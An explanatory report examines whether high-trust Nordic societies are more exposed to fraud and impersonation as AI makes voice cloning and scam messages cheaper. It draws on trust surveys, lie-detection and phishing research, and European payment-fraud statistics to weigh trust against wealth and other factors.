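# Are high-trust societies more exposed to AI-enabled fraud and impersonation?

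## What is a high-trust society, and why might it attract fraud?

A high-trust society is a country where a majority of people, or close to it, say that most others can be trusted. The five Nordic countries (Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden) are the usual example. Economists and political scientists mostly treat this trust as an asset, because people who expect honesty spend less time and money guarding against each other. Police in the region think the same expectation may also help fraudsters. Artificial intelligence adds to this worry, since software can now copy a person's voice and write fluent messages very cheaply. Whether the police are right depends on which kind of trust a fraudster exploits and on what "more exposed" means.

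### How researchers measure trust

Interviewers for the World Values Survey, which has polled people around the world since 1981, ask whether "most people can be trusted" or "you need to be very careful in dealing with people". The European Social Survey, which runs every two years, offers nearly the same choice ("you can't be too careful") on a scale from 0 to 10. In *Trust in others, legal system and politics; European comparison*, Statistics Netherlands counts anyone who answers 6 or higher as trusting. Its 2024 figures are provisional. The values-survey shares in the table come from *Believe A Dane, Not An Albanian*, a ranking by Pallavi Rao of the publisher Visual Capitalist. It uses data up to 2022 from the World Values Survey and its European sister project.

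| Country | Values surveys, up to 2022, from Rao | European Social Survey, 2024, from Statistics Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 74% | no figure |
| Norway | 72% | 72% |
| Finland | 68% | 78% |
| Sweden | 63% | 66% |
| Iceland | 62% | 70% |
| Netherlands | 57% | 70% |
| United Kingdom | 43% (without Northern Ireland) | 51% |
| Germany | 42% | 41% |
| Italy | 27% | 36% |
| France | 26% | 30% |
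| Bulgaria | 17% | 22% |
| Colombia | 5% | not covered |

In the values surveys, trust also exceeds 50% in some countries outside the Nordic region, including Switzerland (59%), New Zealand (57%) and China (63%), although Holmberg and Rothstein (2020), in *Social Trust*, urge caution about answers from authoritarian states. The ranking was fairly similar a decade ago, when the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published comparable shares. Denmark (75%) and Norway (73%) led and Colombia came last with 4%, according to the World Economic Forum's *Do you trust other people?* (2016).

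Levels of trust are much less reliable than country rankings, because they change with the wording of the question. Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don't around the world* (2025) reports that when people were asked in early 2025 whether most people can or can't be trusted, 83% of Swedes and 55% of Americans said they can. The shares were 63% and 37% in the values surveys, where the alternative to trust was advising care. That is milder than calling most people untrustworthy, so some cautious respondents probably change their answer when the question changes. The Swedish surveys that Holmberg and Rothstein analyse use a 0 to 10 scale and count only answers of 7 or higher as high trust, which gives 57% for 2018. The gap between a Swedish figure from one survey and a British figure from another therefore depends heavily on which surveys are compared.

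National averages also hide large differences between groups. In the same Swedish data for 2018, 62% of people over 65 were high trusters, against 42% of those aged 16 to 29 and 35% of the unemployed. A fraudster who calls pensioners is therefore targeting a more trusting group, on average, than one who targets students.

Verian's *Trust in Society* (2026), which surveyed every Nordic country except Iceland, found that most people trust others but think trust in their country is weakening. Agreement that they trust their fellow human beings in everyday life ranged from 79% in Finland to 86% in Denmark. Yet 65% of Danes and 79% of Finns said that social trust in their country had weakened over the past few years, with Norwegians and Swedes in between. Pew, by contrast, found that the share of Swedes who trust others had risen by 12 points since 2020. People seem to judge their own trust and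 their country's quite separately.

It isn't entirely clear what respondents mean when they say whether most people can be trusted. Holmberg and Rothstein favour the reading that respondents are judging the moral standard of their society, so someone who thinks strangers are usually honest will say yes. They argue that people form this view largely by watching officials, and that where public servants take bribes or play favourites, citizens conclude that others cheat too.

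### Trust in strangers, trust in institutions, and reliance on a digital identity

The survey question measures generalised trust, the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted. Institutional trust is confidence in bodies such as banks, the police and the state. In *Social and institutional trust*, Statistics Netherlands asks about institutional trust separately, one institution at a time, including the police and banks.

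The Nordic lead in trust is much smaller for the police than for strangers. In the 2025 survey behind the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time*, 89% of Finns trusted their police, as did 78% of Norwegians, 75% of Icelanders, 73% of Danes and 69% of Swedes. The OECD average was 63%, with France at 65% and Italy at 64%. Sweden is therefore only four or five points ahead of France and Italy on trust in the police, though in the values surveys its share of people who trust strangers is more than twice theirs. These figures suggest that a criminal impersonating a police officer would find nearly as much trust to exploit in France as in Sweden. Confidence in the civil service is lower in Sweden (41%) and Denmark (43%) than the OECD average of 46%.

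Reliance on a digital identity differs from both because it is a habit and need not involve any belief. An electronic identity, or eID, is a digital credential that people use to prove who they are and to sign payments and contracts. Sweden and Norway have separate systems that are both called BankID, and Denmark has MitID. Nearly all adults in these countries use one to log in to their bank and to public services. Even someone who distrusts both strangers and banks still approves requests on their phone several times a week, because there is hardly any other way to pay a bill or see a tax return.

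In one scam, a caller claims to work in the bank's security department and warns that a thief is emptying the customer's account. The scam relies on the customer's confidence in the bank and habit of approving whatever the eID app shows. It doesn't rely on trust in strangers, and if anything it needs the customer to believe that strangers steal. Generalised trust matters more when the fraudster appears as an ordinary stranger, such as a seller on a second-hand site or an admirer on a dating app. Even then, the standard question is only a rough guide, since it doesn't mention an actual encounter. A closer question asks whether people trust those they meet for the first time, and 74% of Swedes, 68% of Norwegians and 52% of Britons say they do, according to the Policy Institute at King's College London's *UK public among most trusting in world*.

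### The vocabulary of fraud

Most of the crimes at issue are forms of social engineering, which means deceiving people into acting against their own interest rather than breaking a technical system. Vishing is fraud by phone call, usually by a caller posing as a bank, the police or a company. Smishing is fraud that starts with a text message. Spoofing means making a call or text appear to come from someone else's number. A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person.

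Banks and lawmakers also sort fraud by who makes the payment. In authorised payment fraud, the criminal tricks the victim into making or approving it. In unauthorised payment fraud, the criminal makes it with stolen access. The same lie can lead to either. If a caller posing as the bank's security department persuades a customer to move savings to a "safe" account, the customer has authorised the payment. If the customer instead reads out a login code and the caller uses it to empty the account, the payment is unauthorised.

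### The claim and its opposite

There are several reasons to think high-trust societies are more exposed to fraud. People who rarely encounter deceit have little practice in spotting it and little reason to check for it. Criminals also gain more by impersonating banks and police when people trust those institutions. States that trust their citizens verify less and publish more, so a stranger can often look up a target's age, address and income before calling. In the Nordic countries, most daily business runs through one electronic ID, so a single successful deception can expose a victim's savings, credit and signed contracts at once. The inhabitants are also rich. Police forces from all five Nordic countries make many of these points in a joint paper, *Nordic threat assessment on online fraud 2024* (2024), published by Økokrim, Norway's economic crime authority. AI removes the need for the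 labour and skill that used to limit the number of convincing impersonations.

Several of those points have nothing to do with trust, which makes the claim hard to test. Wealth is the biggest problem, because trusting countries are usually rich. Pew found that a median of 59% of adults in 16 high-income countries said most people can be trusted, compared with 27% in nine middle-income countries. If criminals prefer trusting countries, wealth alone might explain it.

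The opposing view is that the survey answers may be accurate. Danes may say that most people can be trusted because most people in Denmark are honest, and Colombians may have equally good reason to say the opposite. Our World in Data's *Trust* describes a lack of trust as a potentially rational response to untrustworthy people. It also reports a 2000 experiment with real money by Glaeser and colleagues, in which people who said they trusted others tended to be trustworthy themselves. If that holds for whole countries, a trusting society contains fewer would-be fraudsters. Its members may also be better judges of character, since people who deal with strangers often find out which ones were lying, and people who avoid strangers don't. On this view, trust is different from gullibility and may even protect against it.

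In Glaeser's experiment, the abstract question about whether "most people" can be trusted only weakly predicted whether participants would trust someone with money. A question about their past trusting behaviour predicted it somewhat better. A high national share of people who say most people can be trusted is therefore poor evidence that a given citizen will do as a caller asks.

The opposing view also has a gap, because an accurate opinion of one's fellow citizens may not apply to a caller, who could be in another country. Even local callers are not a representative sample of the population, because honest people rarely phone strangers about their savings. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether trusting people extend their good opinion of others to an unexpected caller or judge the call on its own merits.

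### What "more exposed" means

Arguments about fraud often slide between how many scams people receive, how often these work and how much money disappears. Exposure, the expected fraud loss per person, joins the three:

exposure = attempts received × success rate × average loss

The success rate is the share of attempts that end in a loss. In an invented example, each of a country's million people receives one fraud attempt a year. If 0.1% of attempts succeed and each success costs €1,500, there are 1,000 victims and the country loses €1.5 million. If people are more trusting and the success rate is a fifth higher, at 0.12%, the loss rises to €1.8 million. If the success rate stays at 0.1% but banks halve the average loss to €750, the total falls to €0.75 million. With both changes, the country has 1,200 victims instead of 1,000 but loses €0.9 million instead of €1.5 million.

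More attempts can produce more victims even when people become harder to fool. Suppose AI lets criminals send ten times as many messages, but people become so wary that each message is half as likely to succeed. The same invented country then has 5,000 victims and loses €7.5 million.

The factors also influence one another, which is how a society could literally attract fraud. An attempt earns the criminal €1.50 on average in the starting case and €1.80 in the more trusting version. If a call costs €1.60 to make, counting wages and equipment, criminals will call only the more trusting country, so a small difference in credulity produces a very large difference in attempts. Cheap AI would weaken that effect, because once a call costs a few cents, both countries are worth calling and the more trusting one loses only about a fifth more. On this reasoning, AI would raise fraud everywhere but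 make trust less important in the choice of target, contrary to what the police argument suggests.

Each question in the dispute concerns one of the three factors. The success rate depends on whether trusting people are easier to deceive, whether cloned voices fool listeners and whether warnings help. Call filters and cheap automated messages change the number of attempts. The average loss depends on what a hijacked eID gives access to and on banks' transfer limits, and refund rules determine how much of that loss the customer bears. National fraud totals give only the product of all three, so two countries with identical losses per head may have quite different problems.

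## Are trusting people easier to deceive?

Trust should affect the success rate more directly than the other two factors that make up exposure. If people who think well of strangers are easier to fool, the same scripted phone call should work on a larger share of people in Denmark than in Italy. Psychologists have mostly found that trusting individuals are no easier to fool, and some found that they spot liars better than wary people do. Economists who studied cheating in everyday transactions concluded that trust does have a downside. Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups measured different things.

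### The case that trust is not gullibility

Many people believe that trusting people are easier to deceive. In the talk *Trust and Social Intelligence*, the Japanese social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi described asking hundreds of students about two proverbs, one distrustful and one trusting (you will never meet a devil as you walk through the world). About 66% thought that people who believe the distrustful proverb are smarter. In *Not Pollyannas*, Carter and Weber (2010) asked 46 business students to imagine a firm plagued by dishonest job applicants and choose one of two equally able managers to interview them. Of the 46, 39 chose the distrustful manager over the trusting one, and their most common reason was that trusting people are gullible.

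In *Interpersonal trust, trustworthiness, and gullibility* (1980), the American psychologist Julian Rotter reviewed earlier studies and concluded that high trusters are no more gullible than low trusters. This conclusion depends on his definitions of trust as believing others when there is no clear reason to doubt them, and gullibility as believing them foolishly. Similarly, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes a gullible person as someone who can't or won't see warning signs, such as an email from a bank that was never given the address. On these definitions, a very trusting person can still be hard to fool if the fraud leaves warning signs, but Rotter's conclusion doesn't cover fakes good enough to leave none.

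Rotter also thought that distrustful people are easier targets for con artists, according to the handbook *Psychological Self-Help*. Someone who believes everybody makes money crookedly will find a crooked offer of quick money believable. This argument fits get-rich-quick schemes well but has little bearing on a caller who claims to be protecting someone's savings.

Yamagishi and colleagues studied this question in the laboratory. In Kosugi and Yamagishi's *General trust and judgments of trustworthiness* (1998), participants read stories in which a character was about to choose between a trustworthy act and an untrustworthy one. Those who scored high on a general trust questionnaire reacted more strongly to information that reflected badly on the character. *Judgment Accuracy of Other's Trustworthiness and General Trust* (1997), which reports a related Japanese experiment, describes general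 trust as a default that people use when they know nothing about someone, separate from how they judge a particular person once they know something. *Trust, Gullibility, and Social Intelligence* (Yamagishi, Kikuchi and Kosugi, 1999) brought the experiments together and reported the same pattern throughout.

But a stronger reaction isn't necessarily a better judgement. Suppose a trusting reader is 80% sure that a character will act honestly, and a wary reader is 40% sure. If both drop to 30% on learning that the character once kept a lost wallet, the trusting reader has reacted five times as strongly, but the two now hold the same opinion. In *Trust as an adaptive strategy*, Hayashi and Yosano re-examined the story experiments in four studies and found that the trust questionnaire was unsuitable for the purpose. The paper's subtitle refers to a "symmetry" between the social intelligence of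 high and low trusters.

Carter and Weber's main experiment avoids this problem because its participants' judgments could be marked right or wrong. The researchers filmed business students in mock interviews for a real job. Each student received $20, plus another $20 if the interviewer, who they thought was an expert in lie detection, believed them. The researchers told some students to be truthful throughout and others to tell at least three substantial lies. They then showed eight of the 16 films, four of which contained lies, to 29 people who had filled in Yamagishi's trust questionnaire several days earlier. After each film, the viewers judged whether the applicant had lied.

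Carter and Weber found that trust correlated with the number of correct judgements at 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Nearly all of the advantage came from catching liars (0.54), and the correlation with recognising honest applicants was a negligible 0.12. To check whether high trusters did well merely because they called more applicants liars, Carter and Weber used signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to give one answer. Trust accounted for 24% of the variation in ability and had no significant link with that tendency. Low trusters were as confident as high trusters in their verdicts on the liars, even though they were wrong more often.

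The result is striking, but it comes from 29 people with an average age of 22. With so few, a correlation of 0.53 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.75. The researchers also favoured films with more and bigger lies, which probably made the liars easier to catch. Most importantly, the viewers knew they were supposed to look for lies, while people who answer a call from their bank normally aren't looking for them.

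### Why trust and social skill might grow together

According to Carter and Weber, Yamagishi's explanation is that trusting people take more social risks and learn from the betrayals, while wary people avoid the risks and learn little. Being good at reading others may also make people more trusting, because they will notice in time if their trust is misplaced, while people who read others badly are safer assuming the worst. In his talk, Yamagishi combined the two ideas, claiming that trust and social intelligence "co-evolve".

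Intelligence could also explain a link between trust and lie detection. Popular Science's *Strong Link Established Between Trust and Intelligence* reports an analysis of a large American survey in which more intelligent people were more likely to trust others. If intelligence also helps people detect lies, trust and lie detection will go together even if neither causes the other.

The learning account depends on trusting people sometimes meeting deceivers, so trust would improve people's judgement most where a fair number of strangers are dishonest. Very honest societies, such as the Nordic countries, might produce trusting people who have had little practice at spotting deception. The Japanese and North American experiments compared individuals within one country, so they can't show whether a trusting nation would judge strangers better or worse than a wary one.

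There is also some evidence that victims don't learn much from being deceived. Bukhsh, Daneva and van Sinderen (2025), in *Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan*, asked 164 people to sort 43 emails into genuine messages and phishing (messages that impersonate a trusted sender to extract information). The odds of being among the worse performers were 2.3 times as high for previous phishing victims as for everyone else. This doesn't refute Yamagishi, since people who are easy to fool are more likely to have been victims, and the study didn't measure trust. The earlier research it reviews is divided on whether victims become more careful.

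### How often others cheat trusting people

In *The Right Amount of Trust*, Butler, Giuliano and Guiso (2009) studied how often people reported being cheated rather than how well they could spot deception. They used data from the second round of the European Social Survey, from 2004 and 2005, with about 49,000 respondents. Interviewers asked how often each of four things had happened in the past five years: a bank or insurer had failed to offer the best deal the person was entitled to, a second-hand purchase had quickly proved faulty, a food seller had hidden the worse bits in the packaging, or a plumber, builder or mechanic had overcharged or done unnecessary work.

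People who trusted more reported being cheated less, but Butler and colleagues argue that this simple comparison is misleading because the interviewer measures trust after the cheating has happened. Suppose two people both start at 7 on the survey's trust scale from 0 to 10, and one of them drops to 4 after buying a car that breaks down within a week. When they are interviewed, the data appear to show that trust protects people, even though the two were equally trusting when one of them bought the car.

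The June 2014 revision by Butler and colleagues adds two more reasons. Distrustful people may catch more cheating because they watch more closely, and they may also count small disappointments as cheating. *Trust and Cheating* (Butler, Giuliano and Guiso, 2016) traces people's definitions of cheating to the values their parents taught them, and finds that cooperative values go with a looser definition and competitive values with a stricter one. If people with cooperative values also tend to trust others, they will report less cheating even when they are cheated just as often.

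To get around the problem, the economists used an instrumental variable, something that shifts a person's trust but is not otherwise connected with how often they are cheated. They chose the amount of freedom a person's manager allows at work, such as control over the daily schedule. They reasoned that managers give more freedom to trustworthy employees, and that trustworthy people trust more because they tend to assume others resemble them (psychologists call this false consensus). The method then uses only the part of trust that varies with freedom at work. If people with more freedom report both higher trust and being cheated more often, and freedom is connected with being cheated only through trust, then trust must be responsible. A bad car can't distort this comparison, because a manager doesn't usually know about an employee's car.

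The relationship changed sign in all four areas. The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in trust, about 2.5 points on the 0 to 10 scale.

| Area | 2009 version | June 2014 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Bank or insurer | +1.5 | +1.85 |
| Second-hand goods | +0.24 | +0.57 |
| Food | +1.3 | +1.38 |
| Plumber, builder or mechanic | +0.98 | +1.28 |

These are steps on a scale from 0 (never) to 4 (five times or more), so they only roughly correspond to incidents. The figure for banks is too large to take literally, though the direction of the effect is more believable. In the 2009 version, the figure is three times the average, so the average must be about 0.5. A person one standard deviation less trusting than average would then have a predicted score of minus one, which the scale doesn't allow. The 2014 figures imply a higher average, about 1.5, but the predicted score is still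 below zero.

### Doubts about the cheating results

The method only works if freedom at work affects cheating through trust alone. Butler and colleagues saw no obvious reason why it wouldn't, but they acknowledge one weakness in the 2014 revision. If managers give more freedom to skilled employees, those employees may report more cheating only because they are better at recognising it. The revision includes controls for education and income, which partly address this. The problem seems worst for the bank question, where the effect is largest. People have to know what deal they were entitled to before they can report being cheated, and a senior employee with a mortgage, a pension and some investments has more chances to find out.

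The 2009 version contains a second test, which uses average trust in the family's country of origin instead of freedom at work. It covers about 4,300 immigrants and their children. A Swedish immigrant being cheated by a mechanic in Germany can't change average trust in Sweden, so this test also avoids the problem of timing. Among people who had migrated themselves, those from high-trust countries reported more cheating by banks, repairers and food sellers. The result for second-hand goods was in the same direction but too imprecise to be conclusive. There was no effect for the children of immigrants.

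The effect for banks and repairers was large among migrants who had arrived less than 20 years earlier, but smaller and not statistically significant among longer-settled migrants. Butler and colleagues interpret this as slow learning, and suggest that people learn more slowly about services they rarely buy and can't easily judge.

If that reading is right, trust is dangerous when it doesn't match how honest the people one deals with are. A Swede's trust works well in Sweden but poorly in a place with more cheats, or on a call from a fraud gang abroad. The Swede would need to make several expensive mistakes, or get a good deal of second-hand information, to learn the difference.

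However, the immigrant test is the less secure of the two. The main text of the 2014 revision omits it and explains that inherited trust is a doubtful instrument here because people may also inherit ideas about what counts as cheating. Someone who grew up among honest tradesmen, for instance, might complain about a bill that would seem normal to someone from elsewhere. The 2009 abstract listed the cheating results area by area as findings. The abstract of the article that Butler and colleagues published in 2016 instead presents a link between trust and income as the main finding, and the idea that trusting people are cheated more often as an interpretation of that link.

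Even if every estimate is correct, the cheating results are fairly relevant to fraud on second-hand marketplaces but only indirectly relevant to a call from a fake bank security department. The survey questions cover poor deals, faulty goods and inflated bills, but not people who pretend to be someone else. Someone overcharged by a plumber knows who the plumber is, whereas bank impersonation depends on a false identity, and customers can lose their savings in an afternoon.

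### The right amount of trust

The income result comes from a simple model. An investor has wealth E and puts an amount S into a venture run by a partner chosen at random. A fraction π of partners is honest and returns an agreed share γ of the proceeds f(S), while the others keep everything. The investor's true average income is E − S + πγf(S). But the investor doesn't know π and acts on a belief τ about it, so they invest until τγf′(S) = 1. A slightly more trusting investor therefore puts in a little more, and their true average income changes by about (π/τ − 1) times the extra amount. Income rises with trust while τ is below π, peaks when the two are equal, and falls once τ is above π, so a graph of income against trust is hump-shaped.

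The 2014 revision found this hump in 102,298 survey responses from 32 countries, after allowing for education, age, employment and other differences. Household income was highest among people who scored 7 out of 10 for trust. It was 14% lower among those who answered 1 and 7.3% lower among those who answered 10. In a separate Swedish survey with 38,991 responses, the peak came at 9, and people who answered 10 were 7.7 percentage points below it. The hump also appeared in a laboratory game in which 124 students in Rome decided how much money to entrust to each other. Both too much and too little trust lowered their earnings.

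Trusting too little generally reduced income more than trusting too much, especially in trustworthy countries such as Denmark and Norway. The economists estimate that the best trust score for a typical person is 2.6 plus 0.8 times the country's average. That is 6.6 in a country with an average of 5 and 8.2 in one with an average of 7, so the ordinary resident trusts less than would be best for their income. Only the few who trust far more than their neighbours lose income by trusting too much. Household income depends on much besides being cheated, so the lower income of people who answer 10 could have several causes. The economists also found that these people resemble others in education and attitude to risk, which makes it less likely that they are simply an unusual group.

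The two lines of research can both be right if trusting people deal with more strangers but are cheated in a smaller share of those dealings. Carter and Weber themselves expect high trusters to experience more lies and betrayals over time because they take more risks. Suppose a trusting person deals with 20 strangers a year and is cheated by one in 20, while a wary person deals with five and is cheated by one in ten. The trusting person is the better judge but is cheated once a year, while the wary person is cheated once every two years.

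The effect of trust depends on the type of fraud. On a dating app or a second-hand site, people choose how many strangers to deal with, so trust can increase the number of fraud attempts they face. When criminals call or text a list of numbers, trusting and wary people receive the same calls and messages, so the outcome depends on how they judge them.

### Believing people by default

Most people are poor at telling lies from truth. Carter and Weber cite Bond and DePaulo's review of many lie-detection experiments, which found that people were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies. Police officers, judges and psychiatrists did no better than the general public.

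The American communication researcher Timothy Levine explains this pattern with truth-default theory, which he set out in 2014. People normally accept a statement without weighing up whether it is true, and begin to doubt it only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie, a story that doesn't fit the facts or a warning from someone else. Levine considers this habit sensible because most of what people hear is honest. For example, if one call in 100 is a lie, someone with average skill who scrutinised every call would have about an even chance of catching it, and would wrongly suspect 39 of the 99 honest callers.

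On this theory nearly everyone believes others by default, including people who tell an interviewer that you can't be too careful. People differ in how easily a prompt makes them doubt, and this could vary between countries. Hearing many stories about fake bank calls, for example, gives a person a prompt to doubt such a call. Levine also argues that people usually uncover lies through evidence, often much later, and that a person's manner is a poor guide to honesty. The point about manner conflicts with Carter and Weber, whose high trusters seemed to benefit from watching how the applicants behaved.

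Rare dangers are also harder to catch, because people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it seldom appears. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, participants found 58% of targets when half the trials contained one and 40% when a tenth did, after a correction for false alarms. One explanation is that people who nearly always answer "nothing here" get into the habit of answering quickly and stop searching too soon.

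Montañez, Golob and Xu (2020), in their review *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, conclude that the same holds for social engineering: the rarer the attacks, the more susceptible people are to them. This may be the best psychological argument that high-trust societies are vulnerable, although it doesn't depend on trust itself. If fraud has been rare in a country, its residents will miss more of it when it arrives. The argument also suggests that the weakness is temporary, because people who receive scam messages every week should begin to notice them. It is unclear how far results from an hour of searching images on a screen apply to years of ordinary phone calls, and people searching images, unlike people answering the phone, know that there is something to find.

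### Phishing studies that measured trust

Phishing studies test something closer to actual fraud, but few measure trust and those that do disagree. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), which reviews earlier work on phishing, summarises a 2010 study by Wright and Marett that followed 299 business undergraduates for nine weeks and tested whether they fell for a phishing email. The students' disposition to trust made no significant difference, but those with more "suspicion of humanity" were significantly less likely to be deceived. Since suspicion of humanity sounds like the reverse of generalised trust, both sides of the dispute can cite the study. It also suggests that small differences in the wording of a trust questionnaire can change the result.

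*Real or bogus* (2018) measured trust by how much of their $5 participants sent to a stranger, who could then choose whether to return some. They sent $2.85 on average, and those who sent more also did better on a quiz on telling genuine interfaces from phishing. This agrees with Carter and Weber, although *Real or bogus* contradicts itself on whether the trusting participants raised more false alarms.

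Other work finds that trust makes people more vulnerable. *A review of organization-oriented phishing research* (2024) reports that trust significantly affects vulnerability to spear phishing, in which the attacker sends credible-looking material tailored to a particular person's situation, especially in Middle Eastern countries. In the Pakistani study, emails that invoked authority or urgency deceived more people, and messages in the name of services such as Gmail and LinkedIn worked better than those in the name of a government body. The criminals in these cases seem to benefit from confidence in a familiar sender, which is closer to institutional trust than to trust in strangers. Montañez and colleagues find that a person's cultural background affects susceptibility but that the influence of personality is unclear.

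### From job interviews to texts and calls

The skill that Carter and Weber found depends heavily on seeing and hearing the liar. High trusters were much more likely to say they had paid attention to the applicants' voices (a correlation of 0.61) and fidgeting (0.43), which earlier research had identified as real but imperfect signs of deceit. Text messages and emails convey neither. A phone call conveys the voice but not the fidgeting, and that voice may soon be cloned or wholly synthetic, in which case any signs of nervousness in it may be unrelated to the criminal who typed the words.

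Professional fraudsters also differ from the liars in Carter and Weber's study, who were students posing as applicants and had made up their lies shortly before, for an extra $20. A professional may tell the same story dozens of times a day and drop the versions that fail. Fraudsters can also frighten their victims, which the filmed applicants couldn't do to the people watching them. Montañez and colleagues describe how acute stress narrows attention to whatever seems to be causing it. Someone who reads that a thief is emptying their account may concentrate on the thief and overlook the odd sender address or the warning at the edge of the screen.

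There is therefore little reason to expect high trusters to keep their advantage over the phone or in writing. *Real or bogus* is the main evidence that they might, but its quiz tested whether people could recognise a fake interface, which depends more on knowledge than on judging character. The simplest defence against a fake security department also depends more on knowledge. A customer who knows that banks don't ask people to move money to a "safe" account can hang up however honest the caller sounds, without thinking any worse of strangers.

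## Do high-trust countries lose more to fraud?

Banks in the Nordic countries report a higher value of fraud per inhabitant than banks in most of Europe. But in surveys, people in poorer countries, which are usually also less trusting, more often say that a scam has cost them money. Both can be true, because the bank figures measure the amount of money involved and the surveys measure how many people lost any. It is harder to tell whether trust causes either pattern, because trusting countries also tend to be rich, use little cash and publish a lot about their citizens.

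### How many people lose money

Researchers have rarely asked representative samples in several countries the same questions about fraud. *A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting* (Houtti, Roy and colleagues, 2024) describes the best attempt, which covered 8,369 adults in 12 countries. Sweden had 533 respondents, and the rest lived in Belgium, Britain, Egypt, France, Hungary, Indonesia, Mexico, Romania, Slovakia, South Africa and South Korea. Respondents said whether anyone had targeted them with a scam in the past year and, if so, whether they had lost money.

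In the average country, 15% of respondents had lost money. The share was highest in South Africa, at 25%, and was 7% in South Korea, where income per head is more than three times South Africa's. Richer countries tended to have a smaller share of respondents who had lost money. Across the 12 countries, the rank correlation between income per head and that share, which compares the countries' order on the two measures, was −0.73. If the two were unrelated, a correlation this strong would occur by chance about seven times in a thousand.

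The types of scam also vary with national income. Job, investment and other money-making scams were far more common in poorer countries (−0.90), while fake online shops showed no significant link with income. Houtti and colleagues connect the many job scams in South Africa with its 32% unemployment rate. People who badly need work have a reason to answer a doubtful job offer even if they distrust strangers, so poverty may make people vulnerable to scams even where trust is low.

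Sweden's results seem to support the Nordic police. Relatively few Swedes said that a scammer had targeted them, but a high share of those who did had lost money. Egypt and Mexico had the same pattern. Across all 12 countries, however, Houtti and colleagues found no relationship between the share of people targeted and the share of those people who lost money (0.04). They had considered whether people who rarely encounter scams are less alert to them, which would resemble the prevalence effect. They suggest that criminals may use more sophisticated methods where people have become wary, which would hide any benefit of experience.

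The Swedish result is also uncertain. If 30% of the 533 Swedes had been targets, the loss rate would rest on 160 people, and a measured rate of one in three would be compatible with a true rate of about 26% to 41%. The answers also depend on which attempts people remember and count. Someone who deletes a text about an unpaid parcel fee may have forgotten it by the evening. If Swedes forget failed attempts more readily than Belgians do, the survey will show few targets and a high loss rate in Sweden even if Swedes are no easier to fool.

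The survey included no question about trust. Adding trust figures from elsewhere would not help much, because Sweden is the only one of the 12 countries where most people trust strangers, so any apparent effect of high trust could not be separated from other features of Sweden. With 12 countries, a rank correlation also has to reach about 0.58 in either direction to pass the usual significance test, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect. The survey does show that people in several low-trust countries often lose money to scams, so general wariness is not enough to protect a population.

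Houtti and colleagues report that an earlier survey for the European Commission, published in 2020, found that people encounter more fraud in countries where a large share of the population shops online. The Nordic countries presumably belong in that group, which seems inconsistent with the low figure for Sweden four years later. Both surveys rely on people's memory of attempts, so the share who lost money is probably the more reliable number. Neither result shows how much each victim lost.

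### Payment fraud on a single definition

European law requires banks and other payment firms to report fraudulent payments twice a year, using a common definition. The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB) combine the results, and their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) gives a total of €4.2 billion for 2024, 17% more than in 2023. The table shows the total per person for each European country in the earlier comparison of trust, except Britain, which is outside the scheme.

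| Country | Trust in strangers, values surveys | Population, millions | All payment fraud per head, 2024 | Of which credit transfers | Of which cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 74% | 6.0 | €12.3 | €6.3 | €5.4 |
| Norway | 72% | 5.6 | €18.9 | €12.2 | €6.6 |
| Finland | 68% | 5.6 | €14.2 | €11.5 | €2.6 |
| Sweden | 63% | 10.6 | €13.9 | €11.0 | €2.7 |
| Iceland | 62% | 0.39 | €17.2 | €8.7 | €8.1 |
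| Netherlands | 57% | 18.0 | €10.3 | €7.9 | €2.1 |
| Germany | 42% | 83.5 | €8.4 | €5.7 | €1.5 |
| Italy | 27% | 59.0 | €4.7 | €2.7 | €1.3 |
| France | 26% | 68.5 | €13.3 | €5.1 | €7.1 |
| Bulgaria | 17% | 6.4 | €1.6 | €0.9 | €0.7 |
| All reporting countries | | 455 | €9.1 | €5.5 | €2.8 |

Credit transfers, which are payments from one bank account to another, are the most relevant to trust. In 74% of the fraud in the credit transfer column, by value, the criminal manipulated the payer into making the transfer. Most card fraud involves stolen card details and has little to do with whether the cardholder trusts strangers. Card fraud makes up more than half of the French total, so France's position close to Sweden in the overall column is weak evidence of how easily French people believe a caller.

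All five Nordic countries are above the European average for fraudulent transfers, and Norway, Finland and Sweden are at about twice the average. Germany, where trust is middling, is almost exactly at the average, and Italy and Bulgaria, where trust is low, are well below it. The rank correlation between trust and transfer fraud per head in these ten countries is 0.81. This is the best evidence for the police argument.

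The data from these ten countries can't separate trust from wealth. Ranking the countries by GDP per head instead of trust gives a correlation of 0.73 with transfer fraud, and GDP per head and trust are correlated at 0.77. When GDP per head is held constant, the correlation between trust and fraud falls to about 0.56, and one that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. Adding Belgium would weaken the link further. Its banks reported €18.3 of transfer fraud per head, more than banks in any Nordic country, although Belgians trust strangers less than people in any Nordic country do.

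The EBA and ECB also publish the number of fraudulent transfers, so the loss per head can be split into how often fraud succeeds and the average loss. How often fraud succeeds depends on both the number of attempts and the success rate.

| Country | Fraudulent transfers per 1,000 people, 2024 | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 3.9 | €2,960 |
| Sweden | 3.7 | €2,920 |
| Norway | 3.1 | €3,870 |
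| Denmark | 1.7 | €3,690 |
| Netherlands | 5.3 | €1,490 |
| France | 1.9 | €2,650 |
| Germany | 1.8 | €3,080 |
| Bulgaria | 0.3 | €3,140 |
| All reporting countries | 2.6 | €2,160 |

The five Nordic countries together had 3.2 fraudulent transfers per 1,000 people, about 25% more than the European average. The average transfer was about €3,200, nearly 50% more. So the Nordic excess comes more from bigger losses than from more frequent ones. The size of a loss depends heavily on how much money the victim has, though trusting people might also send larger sums as well as sending them more often.

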